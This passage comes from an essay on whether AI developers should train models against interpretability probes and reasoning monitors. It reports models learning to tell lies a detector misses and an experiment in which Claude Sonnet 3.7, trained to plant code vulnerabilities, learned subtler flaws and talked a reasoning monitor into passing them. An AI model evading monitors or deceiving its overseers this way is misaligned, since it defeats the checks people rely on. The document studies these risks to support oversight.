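Nanda also thought the research was safe because fitting internal signals into a leading laboratory's training software would be a massive nuisance. This looks like the weakest part of the case. Another researcher answered that running a probe on finished replies and adding its score to the reward would take a few days' work, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying". In mid-2026 the interpretability company Goodfire began private testing of a training platform that offers rewards from probes.

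### Byrnes's exception

For language models as people now train them, Steven Byrnes accepts the whole argument against training on internal signals. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends only a different design, modelled loosely on the brain, in which the training signal can't alter what the detector reads.

The design separates beliefs, which change when predictions turn out wrong, from desires, which change in response to reward. Desires are a learned score for each thought or plan, perhaps just a weighted sum over the beliefs. A detector reads the beliefs and its output affects the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so nothing directly pushes the beliefs towards a form the detector can't read. Byrnes's example is compassion. People are distressed when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some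 part of the brain must be reading beliefs and turning them into reward.

A language model stores whatever serves as its beliefs and desires in the same set of weights, and the gradient can change any of those weights. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen parameters, but nobody knows whether a model has separate parameters for beliefs and for desires.

Byrnes weakened the claim shortly after publishing it. The system might already have two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. If it happens to try the other, the reward makes that plan more likely next time, even though no gradient reached the beliefs. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, some language models likewise learned to tell the lies that the detector missed, although no gradient reached the detector.

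### Goodfire and intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example, which it calls intentional design. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) illustrates this with maths solutions written in pirate-speak. A model trained on them gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the gradient into parts, labels each part by the feature it would strengthen, and aims to let the developer keep the parts that improve maths and discard those that teach pirate-speak.

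Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop", meaning that a method should avoid blocking something the model keeps learning from the data. The company says it has algorithms that follow this principle, but the essay doesn't explain them.

Goodfire accepts that a model will learn to fool a probe if the gradient simply runs through the probe, but denies that this must happen under every training method. Its main evidence is its own work on hallucinations, which Prasad and colleagues reported. Goodfire says that the reward used there, which was based on a frozen copy of the model, kept working over billions of tokens of training.

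To keep an independent check, Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly. A test before release happens once, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) or AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. It also admits that its most successful tools rely on shared assumptions about how models represent information, so they could fail together.

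*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) calls the plan an instance of the forbidden technique, but its discussion leaves open whether selecting parts of a gradient differs enough from penalising bad thoughts to matter. One answer was that the difference matters only if developers understand every part, because otherwise the pressure moves into the parts they don't understand. The pirate example gives this answer some support, since Goodfire itself found that the model can route around a blocked direction.

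Another critic, in the discussion thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, says Goodfire's whole value proposition is to measure misalignment and then train against the measurement. That is an overstatement, since Goodfire's *Our Series B* lists scientific discovery as the platform's other main use. But the company does have money at stake. It announced intentional design together with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Independent replications of its results would therefore be stronger evidence than further reports from the company.

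### Holding some detectors back

A more moderate position is that training on a detector does serious damage only when developers have no other reliable detector left. Training on one probe may ruin it, but that loss is acceptable if other detectors still work and nobody has trained on them. People who hold this position reject the claim that the damage outweighs the gain, and would have developers choose which detectors to train on instead of banning the practice.

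*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some of the available signals for training and others for evaluation, and *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some are more useful in training and others when held back. But two detectors can miss the same faults. A second probe trained on the same examples at the same layer may add very little, while a log of the model's actions can reveal a fault that every probe misses.

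Some evidence suggests that training on several different monitors makes it harder for a model to evade detection. In an Anthropic experiment that the April post describes, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put vulnerabilities into code without getting caught. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler vulnerabilities. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. When the model faced both monitors together, reasoning no longer raised its success rate. The post concludes that with enough variety it might even be safe to train on every detector. That seems too optimistic, because no detector would be left out of training to show whether the training had gone wrong.

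### Retraining until the probe is silent

Holding a probe out of training prevents gradient descent from optimizing the model against it, but developers still respond to the probe's readings. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this creates much weaker pressure than training against the probe.

MacDermott imagines a set of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers discard each model that fails and try another method at random, the model they end up with has the same 50% chance. If they instead penalise failure during training,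 and the test is easy to fool, MacDermott expects the chance to stay near 10%, because misaligned models learn to pass.

The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are unrelated, and a commenter objected that they would be correlated. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the methods work and that none do, so the average is still 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first five attempts fail and the sixth passes, the chance falls to 34%, and after ten failures it falls to 19%, because a long run of failures suggests that none of the methods work. In that case, any model that passes is a misaligned one that the test failed to catch.

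Training a large model is expensive, so developers also have a strong reason not to start again each time they find a fault. Suppose they instead keep training the same model whenever a held-out probe detects a fault, without ever passing a gradient through the probe. Each round has a 30% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of hiding it and a 60% chance of changing nothing. After one round, the chance that the fault is hidden is 10%. If they continue until the probe no longer detects it, that chance rises to 25%. If they treat ten separate faults this way during the model's development, the chance that at least one ends up hidden is 94%.

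These percentages are invented, but they show why a held-out probe can lose its independence when developers keep retraining until it stops flagging the model. Its result is most informative when developers discard a failed model and make the next attempt independently of it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Mowshowitz makes a similar point about AI development in general, comparing repeated patching of the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. As a partial remedy, developers can leave another probe unused until the end and report how many attempts came before the one that passed.

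MacDermott accepts that none of this helps much if aligned models are rare and tests are poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Keeping the earlier version

Another proposal would let developers train on internal signals as long as they keep a copy of the model from before that training. They would run their safety evaluations on the earlier version, trust the new version no more than the earlier one, and make both equally available to the public. They would also do no further capabilities training afterwards, since it could produce new faults and favour those the detector misses.

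The earlier version would give researchers a model whose internal signals nobody had trained on, but it can reveal only faults that existed before the later training. Publishing it could also make harmful help available again, since the earlier versions in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments gave such help. Giving outside evaluators access to the earlier version instead of publishing it would keep most of the benefit with less risk.

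### What the laboratories have promised

The leading laboratories' clearest commitments concern written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on it. In a later report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI said it still aims "to avoid grading model CoTs during RL training". It had graded some by accident, and found those incidents less worrying after studying them. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that it has changed its training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice".

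Developers can break such commitments through carelessness. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to training signals. One error went unnoticed for a long time. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, seemingly because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this.

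A laboratory could keep all of these promises about written reasoning and still train on a probe's score. In April 2026, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* described developers as doing little or no training on internal detectors, but that describes current practice and doesn't commit them to continuing it.
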